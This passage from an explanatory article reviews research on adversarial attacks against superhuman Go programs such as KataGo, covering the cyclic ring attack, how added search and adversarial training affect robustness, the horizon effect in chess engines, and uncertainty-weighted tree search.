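The post's author doubted that this was the full explanation, because KataGo solves simpler problems that also involve liberties inside a group. Wu replied that these successes support the theory, since KataGo fails only when a large ring is present. Editing a position to break the ring removes the error even if the inner group stays surrounded. He was more than 70% confident in the general explanation.

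The adversary learned to beat KataGo with search only late in its training. After about 220 million training steps, it consistently beat KataGo without search by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, but it won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. At about 270 million steps, it switched mainly to capturing ring-shaped groups, but it still did poorly against search until nearly 500 million. At 498 million steps, its training curriculum had reached only 256 visits. By 545 million, the curriculum had reached 131,072 visits, and the adversary was winning 95.7% of games at 4,096. Someone testing it at 400 million steps would have concluded that search was an effective defence.

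### Other programs and a human attacker

Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind independently attacked a replica of AlphaZero. Like Wang and colleagues, they trained an adversary against a fixed opponent, used the opponent's network to predict its moves and gradually raised the opponent's search budget. Wang and colleagues report that this adversary won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits.

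The replica is proprietary and has never played KataGo or a human, so its strength is uncertain. Wang and colleagues estimated it in three ways, and the estimates ranged from about the level of the world's 300th-best player to slightly above the best human. The result is therefore weaker evidence about superhuman play than KataGo's losses are, but it shows that the problem is not confined to one program or one research team. *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* describes the two exploits as distinct and treats them as strong evidence about the AlphaZero approach in general.

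People can carry out the cyclic attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on Wang and colleagues' team, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then used it without computer help. Pelrine places a small group where the program will surround it, loosely encircles the program's surrounding stones, and fills their liberties before the program defends. The attacker must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

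*Human games*, another page on the project's website, lists Pelrine's results. Pelrine beat KataGo and another open-source program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits a move. The researchers report no win rate at that budget, so these games show only that the attack can work there. At 4,096 visits, Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero. Pelrine also won 14 of 15 games against a customised KataGo, the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server. In the remaining game, the capture succeeded but the program had enough points to win. Pelrine also beat this program after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a top professional would almost never lose to anyone.

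Pelrine could not run KataGo's network during these games, so the attack does not depend on predicting the program's exact moves. The trained adversary relies on prediction much more. Without retraining, and while still modelling its opponent as KataGo, it won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Both programs still misjudged ring positions as badly as KataGo did when Wu entered them by hand, and Pelrine's wins show that an attacker can exploit this in Leela Zero.

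### What the falling win rate measures

The same caution applies to KataGo's improvement with search. Wang and colleagues point out three reasons, other than better judgement by KataGo, why the adversary could win less often.

The adversary may simply predict KataGo less well as the search budget grows, because A-MCTS-S assumes that KataGo plays without search. An earlier version of the adversary, trained against at most 256 visits, lost some games using a variant of A-MCTS-S but won every test game using A-MCTS-R. Prediction errors also account for some of KataGo's nine wins in fifty games at one million visits. In five of the nine, the adversary had reached a winning position and then made a mistake.

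The researchers returned to the last winning position in each of those five games and let the adversary choose its move again with A-MCTS-R. The adversary found the right move in two of the games when it simulated 10 of KataGo's visits, and in all five when it simulated 100,000. Winning all five games would have raised its win rate from 82% to 92%.

A KataGo that searches much more may also play differently from the one the adversary trained against, and ten million visits is 76 times the largest budget in the training curriculum. An adversary can do worse against a program that is different but not better. By the end of its training, the pass adversary beat KataGo's strongest network in nearly every game but won only about 22% of games against an older, weaker one.

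Finally, Wang and colleagues suggest that search may make KataGo less likely to form rings without making it better at judging them. Their game analysis gives this explanation little support, at least at 1,600 visits. In all ten of the adversary's losses that they examined, KataGo had formed a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four of those games, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn with correct play, but let it escape. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, mostly with moves that it might have played anyway to tidy up a won game. These wins are therefore weak evidence that KataGo had recognised the danger.

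Testing the program on fixed positions avoids all three problems, because no adversary has to predict its moves or steer the game. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested KataGo on positions from 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. They added one or two stones in settled areas of the board, where a stone makes almost no difference to who wins, and looked for positions where KataGo switched from a good move to one that cut its winning chances by at least 50 percentage points, as judged by a stronger KataGo using 800 visits. The attack on a game counted as a success if any of its positions produced such a mistake. The researchers repeated the attack at every search budget, so each result comes from an attack adapted to that budget.

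| KataGo's visits | Games with a bad move after one added stone | Games with a bad move after up to two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

The paper's abstract gives 58% for losing moves at 50 visits, but the detailed results give that figure for a separate attack on KataGo's estimate of who is winning. A very small search seems to have made KataGo slightly easier to mislead with one stone, although the rise from 84% to 100% is a difference of only three games. At 50 visits, search clearly helped. Search also made the remaining mistakes subtler. Three amateur players recognised all the mistakes they were shown that the network made without search, but only 70% of those made by programs that searched.

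Changing the network's input also helped, without any search. Lan and colleagues noticed that KataGo relied heavily on knowing the last move, and that the added stones hid the real last move. They averaged the network's move probabilities over two versions of the move history, one reordered. This cut the attack's success rate to 58% with one added stone and 89% with two, both lower than with 25 visits of search.

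The study provides little evidence about large search budgets because it stopped at 50 visits. Its attacker also has powers that no real opponent has. Wang and colleagues object that the altered move history includes a poor move that KataGo never chose, and that an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves could simply make it resign. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had not found a way to steer a game into such positions.

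Wang and colleagues ran their own fixed-position tests on games that KataGo had lost, in a few cases with up to a billion visits a move. More search often, but not always, found the move that would have saved the game. They conclude that search is "a valid tool for improving robustness" but will not make an agent fully robust by itself. They do not consider it a practical defence against the cyclic attack, because KataGo still lost most of its games even when it searched for longer than many uses would allow.

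## The horizon effect: losses beyond the reach of the search

KataGo may have kept losing at ten million visits because the capture of the ring was still too many moves away for its search to find. Chess programmers ran into the same kind of failure in the 1960s. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, called it the horizon effect and attributed it to the interaction between the rule that ends the search and the function that evaluates the positions where it ends.

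### Delaying moves in chess

The best chess programs of that time looked about five moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move, and evaluated the final positions mostly by counting pieces. Piece counts are misleading if the search stops in the middle of an exchange. A program that looks one move ahead may take a defended rook with its queen, because the recapture comes just after the search ends.

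The standard remedy is quiescence search. When the program reaches its maximum depth, it continues searching captures until the position is quiet, meaning that no capture would change the balance of pieces, and then evaluates the position. This prevents the queen blunder, but because the extra search considers only captures, the program can still miss a loss that depends on a non-capturing move beyond the maximum depth.

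Berliner's doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), gives an example with a main search three moves deep. A black pawn attacks White's bishop, and if the bishop retreats, Black traps and wins it by advancing another pawn. The program finds this loss when it examines the retreat, so it tries pushing a central pawn to attack a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, so Black does better to take the pushed pawn. White then retreats the bishop, which is the third and last move of the main search. The quiescence search that follows tries only captures, so it misses the pawn advance that traps the bishop. The program therefore evaluates the position as if losing the pawn had saved the bishop, and gives up the pawn.

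On the next turn the bishop is still doomed, and the same calculation leads the program to give up a rook for a bishop. Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row, turning a winning position into a hopeless one. The horizon effect therefore both hides a loss and leads the program to choose moves that push the loss past the last position it examines, even when those moves make its position worse.

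Berliner also described a positive horizon effect, in which a program takes a small gain because a larger one is too far ahead for its search to reach. In one example, it rushes a pawn towards promotion, and Black can stop the pawn by sacrificing a knight. A slower bishop manoeuvre would have prevented the sacrifice and let the pawn promote.

Programmers also used extensions, which search selected lines further than the rest. When Greenblatt's program of 1967 found a new best line, it followed that line for another two moves to check whether the advantage lasted. In the bishop example, this check is enough to reach the trapping move. It doesn't help against a threat that takes two or more moves to carry out, and Berliner concluded that merely shifting the horizon would not solve the problem. In 1992, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, the computer scientist Tony Marsland still called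 the effect "an unresolved defect of chess programs".

Human players learned to exploit the horizon effect. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, translated from a 1983 article, describes a position in which White loses to Black's pawns if he takes a knight trapped in the corner. Against a popular chess computer on a low setting, Friedel moved the white king away instead. The computer could have won by bringing its king forward, but its search showed that it would then lose the knight. To delay that loss, it pushed two pawns, one after the other, to squares where White's bishop could take them, and White got a draw. Much like the Go adversary's moves, White's first move was nonsense by ordinary standards and worked only because of how this opponent searched.

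More computation did fix errors of this kind. Friedel tried to recreate another of these failures, in which Black gives up a win to save a rook, with a modern engine limited to a thousandth of a second per move, but the engine still won easily.

### The soft horizon of Monte Carlo tree search

MCTS has no fixed depth. How far it looks along a line of play depends on how many visits the line attracts, and the PUCT rule decides this from the priors and the average values. Suppose that each move in a line receives a share $q$ of the visits to the position before it. After $N$ visits, a position $d$ moves down the line has received about $Nq^d$ of them, so the search reaches a depth of roughly

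$$d \approx \frac{\log N}{\log(1/q)}.$$

| Share of visits that each move receives | Depth reached with 1,600 visits | With 10 million | With 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 moves | 23 moves | 29 moves |
| 10% | 3 moves | 7 moves | 9 moves |
| 1% | 1 move | 3 moves | 4 moves |

These figures are rough because the shares change during a real search, but they show why people call the horizon of MCTS soft. A single search may look more than twenty moves ahead along lines to which the network assigns a high probability, and only three along lines to which it assigns a low one.

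Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the AlphaZero type, on Plaskett's puzzle, a composedchess position in which White can force mate in 15 moves. After examining 60 million positions, Leela had not found the mate. It had devoted 92.5% of its search to a different first move, a capture, and only 7.4% to the winning one. The network's priors for these moves were 15.8% and 7.4%, a difference too small to explain such a lopsided search. The researchers attribute the rest of the imbalance to the puzzle itself, in which White has to sacrifice a knight when already behind and the line looks bad until the search reaches the mate.

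When the researchers played the first move for it, Leela found the mate after searching 5.5 million positions. It had already searched about 4.4 million positions below that move in its original attempt, so it may have been close to the solution. Stockfish, which searches much more broadly, solved the full puzzle in 24 minutes on an ordinary processor. But when given the first move, Stockfish needed about 500 million positions to find the mate, so Leela's selective search was far more efficient when it started from the right move.

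*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* shows how priors affect search across many positions. It studies chess puzzles that the middle layers of Leela's network solve before the final layers switch to a safer move. Leela's search recovers the solution with enough visits, but it needs fewer when its priors come from the second-to-last layer. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's value estimates are already higher for the correct move than for the one it chose, so these are easy cases for search.

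### Short traps that sampling misses

A search can also miss a loss well within the depth it reaches. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) studied this in chess in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*. A player faces a level-$k$ search trap if one of the player's moves would let the opponent force a win within $k$ further moves, counting both sides' moves. A minimax search $k+1$ moves deep will always find such a trap.

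These traps were common. The researchers examined positions from 200 grandmaster games and found traps at level 5 or below in roughly 12% of those reached after 47 moves. In 200 other games, where a third of the moves were random, the share at the same stage was as high as 15%.

The researchers then ran UCT, the older form of MCTS, on positions with traps at different levels. They let it examine as many positions as minimax would need. UCT's values run from −1 for a guaranteed loss to +1 for a guaranteed win, so every trap move should get a value close to −1.

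| Level of the trap | UCT's value for its preferred move | UCT's value for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT still ranked the trap move below its preferred move each time, but at levels 5 and 7 the difference was tiny. To test whether this was because UCT had rarely visited the trap move, Ramanujan and colleagues started the search from the position after that move, so that every visit passed through it. UCT then identified the level-3 trap quickly. At levels 5 and 7, its estimate stayed above −0.15 even when it searched ten times as many positions as minimax needed, although some runs identified the level-7 trap.

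UCT searched deep enough to reach the traps, but it followed promising lines far beyond the point where the opponent could already have forced a win. It spent nearly 70% of its time more than five moves deep with the level-5 trap, and nearly 95% of its time more than seven moves deep with the level-7 trap.

These results do not carry over directly to KataGo, which has a policy prior and a trained value network. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, a companion paper, found that adding an evaluation function improved UCT significantly. Ramanujan and colleagues also expected such traps to be very unlikely in Go, because players win by controlling territory and games rarely end abruptly.

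The cyclic attack creates something close to a trap anyway. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a page of game analyses from Wang and colleagues' project, describes a game in which KataGo could have saved its ring until the adversary played move 189. Play continued for another 109 moves after the ring was lost. The position does not meet the formal definition of a trap because the game did not end there, but the result was already settled. Ramanujan and colleagues had predicted that such "soft traps", which severely damage a player's position without ending the game, would be even harder for UCT to distinguish from good moves.

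### Searching the lost positions again

Wang and colleagues tested whether more search would have saved KataGo in ten games that it had lost with 1,600 visits per move. For each game, a Go expert on the team identified the last position from which KataGo could still have won. The expert chose positions with a fairly clear distinction between good and bad moves, because in many Go positions a player can postpone the decision by making a threat elsewhere. The researchers then ran KataGo on these positions with more visits and recorded the move it ranked highest.

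| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The top row is zero because the researchers picked games that KataGo had lost at that budget. The improvement in the rest of the table is real but not perfectly steady. In one game, KataGo chose a winning move at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive one at 100,000 and a winning one again at 250,000.

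By contrast, the researchers took five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits at the last position in each where it could have won. It still chose a losing move in all five. At the speed of the ten-million-visit games, a billion-visit search would take more than four days for a single move on high-end consumer hardware.

The two tests increased the budget by similar factors, about 300 and 1,000, but this rescued eight of ten positions in one and none of five in the other. If the two sets had been equally hard, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. One likely reason for it is that the ten games came from an older version of the adversary, trained against opponents using at most 256 visits, while the five came from the final version, trained against opponents using up to 131,072.

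### Traps that grew deeper

Wang and colleagues suspected that the final adversary had learned to set traps further ahead. They compared 25 games that the older adversary had won against KataGo at 1,600 visits with 25 that the final one had won at ten million visits. In each game, they counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to win until the capture of the ring. The average was 6.36 moves for the older adversary and 8.36 for the final one (t-test, $p = 0.0143$; 95% confidence interval for the difference, about 0.4 to 3.6 moves).

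The counting required some judgement. The researchers assumed the fastest possible capture but included any delaying moves that KataGo had played, so part of the distance may consist of delays like those in Berliner's example.

The comparison also changes the adversary and the search budget together, so it can't show that training alone deepened the traps. A KataGo that searches more will detect some shallow traps, so the games it still loses will tend to involve deeper ones. This selection effect could matter, although Wang and colleagues argue that it cannot be substantial because the adversary won most of its games. If the extra search had removed exactly the shallowest 28% of traps, matching the share of games that KataGo won at ten million visits, and the distances followed a bell curve, selection alone would raise the average by about 1.3 moves. The first assumption is extreme, because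 some of KataGo's wins with large budgets came from the adversary's own mistakes.

Two extra moves can cost a search a great deal. If it has to examine $w$ moves at each step, it must check about $w^d$ lines to see a capture $d$ moves away. For a capture two moves further off, the work grows by a factor of

$$\frac{w^{d+2}}{w^d} = w^2.$$

With $w = 5$ the search needs 25 times as many visits, and with $w = 10$ it needs 100 times as many. If the priors already single out the attacker's best move, the search has to vary only the defender's replies, and the factor for two extra moves drops to about $w$.

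Even the larger factor can hardly explain the billion-visit failures. KataGo solved half of the ten earlier positions with 100,000 visits. For such a position to need more than a billion visits, the search would have to grow by a factor of more than 10,000, and two extra moves would cause that only if $w$ were above 100. KataGo's priors normally concentrate the search on far fewer moves. Either the five captures it missed with a billion visits were much further away, or distance was not the only obstacle.

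### Depth or blindness

KataGo may miss the capture because it is too many moves away, and would play correctly if its search reached it. Alternatively, the network may misjudge the ring and give the decisive moves low priors, so the search rarely explores them even when the capture is close.

The two explanations predict different effects from extra search. If depth is the main problem, KataGo should solve the shortest traps first, and multiplying the search budget by about $w^2$ should let it search two moves deeper. If blindness is the main problem, the amount of search needed should depend on how low a probability the network assigns to the key moves. KataGo should then miss some short traps even with very large searches, but solve some longer ones easily.

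Wang and colleagues' shortest traps offer a rough test. In six of the 25 games at 1,600 visits, only three moves separated KataGo's last chance from the capture. When the researchers searched these six positions again, KataGo found none of the winning moves with 5,000 visits, two with 50,000, four with 250,000 and five with 500,000. It still missed the sixth with a million visits and found it with 2.5 million. The number of visits needed therefore varied at least twentyfold among traps at the same distance.

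That last trap is hard to explain by depth. With 100 legal moves at each turn, there are only a million sequences of three moves. KataGo used enough visits to check them all, so its priors and values must have directed the search to the wrong moves. This is only one position, however, and the other five show that a larger budget usually overcomes a trap this short.

KataGo's predictions during lost games also suggest blindness. A program that judged rings well but searched too shallowly should become less confident as the attacker surrounds the ring and fills its liberties. KataGo's predicted chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go* follows one game, which KataGo played with 4,096 visits a move, in detail:

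| Move number | KataGo's predicted chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |
| 273 | the adversary captures the ring |

By move 268, when the capture was only five moves away, KataGo's search had already predicted a loss twice, with its win prediction returning to 99% in between. These swings took place during a ko, where the rules forbid a player from recapturing a stone immediately, so the player first makes a threat elsewhere. The search may have found the capture, then failed to reach it when a threat delayed it, and gone back to relying on the network's estimate. If so, the swings occurred as the capture moved in and out of the search's horizon, and the prediction returned to 99% because the network misjudged the position.

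David Wu, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, also rejects the idea that these positions are simply too long to calculate. He says that long capturing races and kos can be hard for Go programs, but that the cause here is the ring itself.

But an attack can exploit a blind spot and still be weakened by search. Tseng and colleagues found another exploit, the gift attack, in which a later version of KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. A short sequence of moves is enough to expose this mistake. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but it lost effectiveness at large budgets faster than the cyclic attacks did. Search can more easily correct a mistake that is exposed within a few moves, which suggests that the cyclic attack is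 strong partly because its threat takes more moves to appear.

The evidence therefore favours a combination of the two. Because the network gives little warning about the ring, the search has to reach the capture, and each additional move before the capture increases the amount of search needed. The existing tests can't measure how much each factor contributes, because the positions differed in ring shape and board complexity as well as distance, and an expert had to select and analyse them by hand. A clearer test would keep each position fixed, raise the priors of the key moves and count how many fewer visits KataGo needed. A large drop would point to misdirected search. If the number barely changed, the need for so many visits would have to come from the distance to the capture or the network's misjudgement of the positions along the way.

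## Search in Go programs trained or redesigned to resist the attack

If KataGo's search fails because the network misjudges rings, a network that judges them better should make the search more effective. Tseng and colleagues tested this in 2024 on newer KataGo networks and on two programs of their own. Training on an attack protected well against it, but new ring attacks still won many games, even when the defended programs used 65,536 visits a move.

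### A yardstick for the benefit of search

Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which a victim's win rate rises with its search budget, and it depends on the adversary. When there are several adversaries, Tseng and colleagues use the slowest rise as the program's score. A program therefore scores low if extra search helps little against even one of them.

To judge whether a rise is slow, they also run the program against a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. The program should beat this copy more often as its own budget grows. Since the copy is one possible opponent, the slowest rise over all opponents can't be faster than the rise against the copy. If the program gains much more slowly against an adversary than against its copy, search corrects the exploited weakness less well than it corrects ordinary mistakes.

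Win rates that start from different levels are hard to compare directly, but converting them to Elo points helps. Suppose an adversary's win rate falls from $w_1$ to $w_2$ as the victim's visits rise from $c_1$ to $c_2$. The victim's gain per doubling of its search budget is then

$$g = \frac{400}{\log_2(c_2/c_1)}\left[\log_{10}\frac{w_1}{1-w_1} - \log_{10}\frac{w_2}{1-w_2}\right].$$

For the undefended KataGo, this gave about 40 points per doubling against the cyclic adversary, compared with nearly 150 in ordinary games.

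### Three defences

The first defence was a change to KataGo's own training. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games started from hand-written ring positions based on Wang and colleagues' attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found more positions that the program misjudged. By December 2023, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary.

Tseng and colleagues then trained two new adversaries against the December network, one using a ring attack and the other using the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. David Wu added positions from both to KataGo's training in February 2024. Against the May 2024 network, the ring attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attack's fell from 91% to zero at 512 visits. But a third adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring, beat the May network in 75% of games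 at 4,096 visits.

The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds, starting from the undefended KataGo network. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers then trained the adversary against the improved victim. The final victim, finished in January 2024, was about 107 Elo points weaker at ordinary Go than the original network, but still far stronger than any human.

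Training and search worked well together against an attack the victim had already faced. The final victim beat the previous round's adversary in 74% of games with 8 visits per move and around 97% with 300. The trained network was still unreliable with very little search, but it was accurate enough for a modest search to correct most of its remaining mistakes.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and can relate any patch to any other within one layer. The project's web page *Vision transformer* explains that the ring attack works on KataGo and five other strong Go programs, all of which use convolutional networks. Wu had blamed the local processing in such networks for the miscounted liberties.

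The researchers trained a 16-layer transformer from scratch by self-play, without any ring positions. They estimate that it plays just below the best human at 32,768 visits and above that level at 65,536. It also won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary, which had not trained against the transformer, still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

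The transformer remained highly vulnerable on a 13-by-13 board. It should have done much better there if the problem were that 16 layers are too few to follow a large ring around the board. The researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem. They also trained a small convolutional network in the same way for comparison, and both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger at ordinary Go.

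### How the defended programs respond to search

The table shows the adversaries' win rates against the defended programs. Every adversary used 600 visits per move. The last column is calculated with the formula above, and a dash means the researchers give no exact figure for that budget.

| Victim | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Victim's Elo gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
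| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring with a nearly fixed inner shape | – | 65% | 27% | 70 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large, oblong ring | – | 75% | 56% | 37 |
| Nine-round victim, January 2024 | Ring around a very small group | – | 59% | 42% | 30 |
| Transformer, January 2024 | Ring near the centre | – | – | 78% | – |
| Nine-round victim, January 2024 | "Atari" ring attack | 81% | 4% | – | about 270 |
| Nine-round victim, January 2024 | "Stall" ring attack | 91% | 5% | – | about 300 |
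| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% | – | – | – |

In the first three rows, the victims gained 30 to 70 points per doubling, close to the undefended KataGo's 40 and far below the gain in ordinary games. Tseng and colleagues also found that the defended victims needed more search to beat their strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of themselves. The defences lowered the attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits from 97% to between 59% and 75%, but did little to make additional search more effective against new ring attacks.

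Each of these gains comes from only two win rates, and the adversaries differ, so small differences between rows mean little. The higher win rate at 65,536 visits in the second row doesn't show that KataGo became easier to beat between December 2023 and May 2024. The adversary with the large ring also beat the December network in 35% of games at that budget, compared with 27% for the adversary trained against that network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the earlier adversary had settled on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

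The calculated gains may overstate how much search helps. The adversaries in the first three rows trained against opponents using at most about a thousand visits, so they may lose some games at 65,536 visits only because they are unfamiliar with opponents that search that much.

### Attacks that search defeats

Search was far more effective against the last three attacks in the table. The atari attack won 81% of games against the nine-round victim at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 and none at 8,192. The stall attack's win rate fell almost identically. The gift attack's win rate dropped sharply beyond 1,024 visits.

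When Tseng and colleagues turned off these adversaries' search completely, the adversaries still won 13–29% of games, and with 64 visits they won 55–91%. Their wins at 512 visits were therefore not simply the result of searching slightly more than their victims.

The gift attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to choose the gift but not enough to see what happens next. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo plays those instead, but without them its search is more likely to predict that the adversary will accept the gift, and so to find the loss that follows. These conditions are harder to meet when KataGo searches more. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, reports that Kellin Pelrine reproduced the attack when KataGo used one visit per move, but that several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the gift.

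A ring attack works better whenever the victim searches less around the ring. The attacker can also arrange for the victim's last chance to save the ring to come many moves before the capture. When Pelrine reproduced the attack on KataGo's December 2023 network, the decisive threat to the ring also threatened to cut off and capture other stones, so it looked like a natural move unrelated to the ring. KataGo lost that game with 512 visits a move, and Tseng and colleagues found that it made the same critical mistake with 4,096.

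The danger is less well hidden in another ring attack, the atari attack. The victim's ring contains joints where two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. The adversary threatens to cut one of these joints, and the victim connects it. That move fills the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next turn. Many of the adversary's stones are in atari at this point, meaning that the victim could capture them immediately, and capturing one would have saved the ring. The refutation comes immediately after the mistake, which probably explains why a few thousand visits are enough to find it.

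The stall attack's failure at high search budgets is harder to explain. Its adversary passes for the first few moves and then builds a ring much like the one in the original attack. It also began as a copy of the original adversary, which beats KataGo at ten million visits, so Tseng and colleagues expected it to withstand search. They suggest that the outcome depends on how long an adversary trains and where it starts, but they found no rule that fits every case. The large-ring and stall adversaries both started from well-trained ring attacks and followed similar curricula, yet only the large-ring adversary still worked at high budgets.

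A short refutation therefore explains why two of the three attacks fade, but nobody has shown why the third, the stall attack, fades while others persist.

### What the networks learn about rings

The transformer's mistakes are specific to rings. Tseng and colleagues built a position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black is winning through a ring attack. With 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%, averaged over ten trials. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%. More search also overcame the network's error in the original position, where the estimate for White dropped to 6.5% at 2,048 visits. The capture may be easier to reach on such a small board.

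Wang and colleagues also compared the activity of each layer in KataGo's networks on ring positions with its activity on positions changed just enough to break the ring. Two of these networks had trained on ring positions. Such comparisons can show at which layer a network begins to respond to a ring. But a network may respond to a ring and still misjudge it, so its evaluations and its results against new attacks are better evidence of what it has learned.

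Those results suggest that the two kinds of adversarial training left different weaknesses. The final adversary from the arms race beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096, without having trained against it. The ring adversary trained against the December network won only 5% of games against the nine-round victim. A network that had learned a general rule for rings should not have been so sensitive to the size of the ring or the shape of the group inside it. These variations hardly matter to human players. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can defend against the ring attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the group inside the ring first.

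In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview, Wu describes a shortcut for judging whether an eye is real that usually works for ordinary groups but fails for rings. If the opponent controls two or more of the four points diagonal to an eye, the eye is normally false and won't keep the group alive. But a ring can live with two eyes that both look false by this test, because its stones connect around the ring. People usually understand the exception after seeing a few examples. Wu thinks that networks need examples of very many combinations of eyes, liberties and neighbouring groups, and that some combination will always be missing.

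### KataGo since 2024

Wu says in the same interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to misjudge, because it has trained on many more examples. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, since nobody knows how to make a network reliable across all such positions.

KataGo has also adopted transformers. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues found that their transformer was slower to train than a convolutional network and weaker for the same amount of computation. KataGo's developers released the first official version with transformer support on 29 July 2026, and described the new models as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. They added the first transformers to the main training run on 25 August 2026, and KataGo's highest-rated network is now a transformer. That run has used ring positions since 2022, so the new networks may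 combine two defences that Tseng and colleagues tested only separately.

No adversarial test of these networks appears to have been published as of December 2026, so the 2024 results are still the latest for KataGo. There also appears to be no such test of ResTNet, a 2024 design by another research group that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues report that ResTNet handled a fixed set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but still got some wrong. Testing on fixed positions doesn't measure how it would fare against an adversary trained to beat it.

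## Tree search that accounts for errors in its evaluator

Standard MCTS gives a badly misjudged position the same weight in its averages as an accurately evaluated one. If the evaluator also estimated how wrong each evaluation might be, the search could use that estimate when choosing which positions to explore, averaging their evaluations and picking the final move.

*A Bayesian Approach to Online Planning* (Greshler, Ben Eli and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two moves have estimated values of 15 and 20. Ordinary MCTS keeps returning to the second move and tries the first again only when that move's exploration bonus has grown large enough. If the program knew that the estimate of 15 could be off by 10 and the estimate of 20 by only 2, it should examine the first move much more often, because it could easily be the better one.

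### Chance and lack of training data

Uncertainty is called aleatoric when it comes from chance, such as a roll of dice, and epistemic when it comes from a lack of training data. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) measures epistemic uncertainty as the variance among the predictions consistent with the training data. By this definition, a network's estimate of a position's value can be very uncertain even when the program has the exact rules of the game, as Go programs do.

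Go has no element of chance, but the result still depends on moves that the players have yet to choose, so a network may predict a 50% chance of winning even in a position that it evaluates accurately. It may also predict 99% in a kind of position that was very rare in its training data. The predicted winning chance therefore can't serve as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Programs usually get a separate estimate of the evaluator's error in one of three ways. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) trains several networks from different random starting weights and uses their disagreement as the estimate. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network several times with randomly chosen parts switched off and uses the spread of the results. A network can also have an error head, an extra output trained to predict the size of the network's mistakes.

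### Weighting evaluations by their reliability

Suppose evaluation $v_i$ has a typical error of $\sigma_i$. If the errors are independent, the most accurate way to average several evaluations of the same quantity is to weight each by the inverse of its variance:

$$\bar v = \frac{\sum_i v_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

For example, one evaluation might be 0.9 with an error of 0.3, and another 0.4 with an error of 0.1. Weighting each by the inverse square of its error gives weights of about 11 and 100, so the weighted average is 0.45, compared with 0.65 without weights. If the true value is 0.4, weighting reduces the average's error by four-fifths.

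Now suppose the evaluator wrongly estimates an error of 0.1 for both. The weights are then equal, so the average stays at 0.65. The formula for independent errors gives this average an error of only 0.07, although the average is off by 0.25. Weighting helps only if the estimated error is larger where the evaluator is wrong.

Even when the evaluator correctly estimates that its error is large, the weighted average can stay the same. If every position in the tree contains the same misjudged ring and has the same large estimated error, the weights are again equal. They start to matter when some lines reach the capture and the ring disappears. Suppose 99% of the evaluations are wrongly rated at +0.9. The other 1% come from after the capture, where positions are correctly rated at −0.9 and the estimated error is a third as large. Weighting raises the correct evaluations' share of the average from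 1% to about 8%. The average falls from 0.88 to 0.75, so the losing move still looks very good. The search also has to use the error estimates to send more visits towards the capture.

### Passing error estimates up the tree

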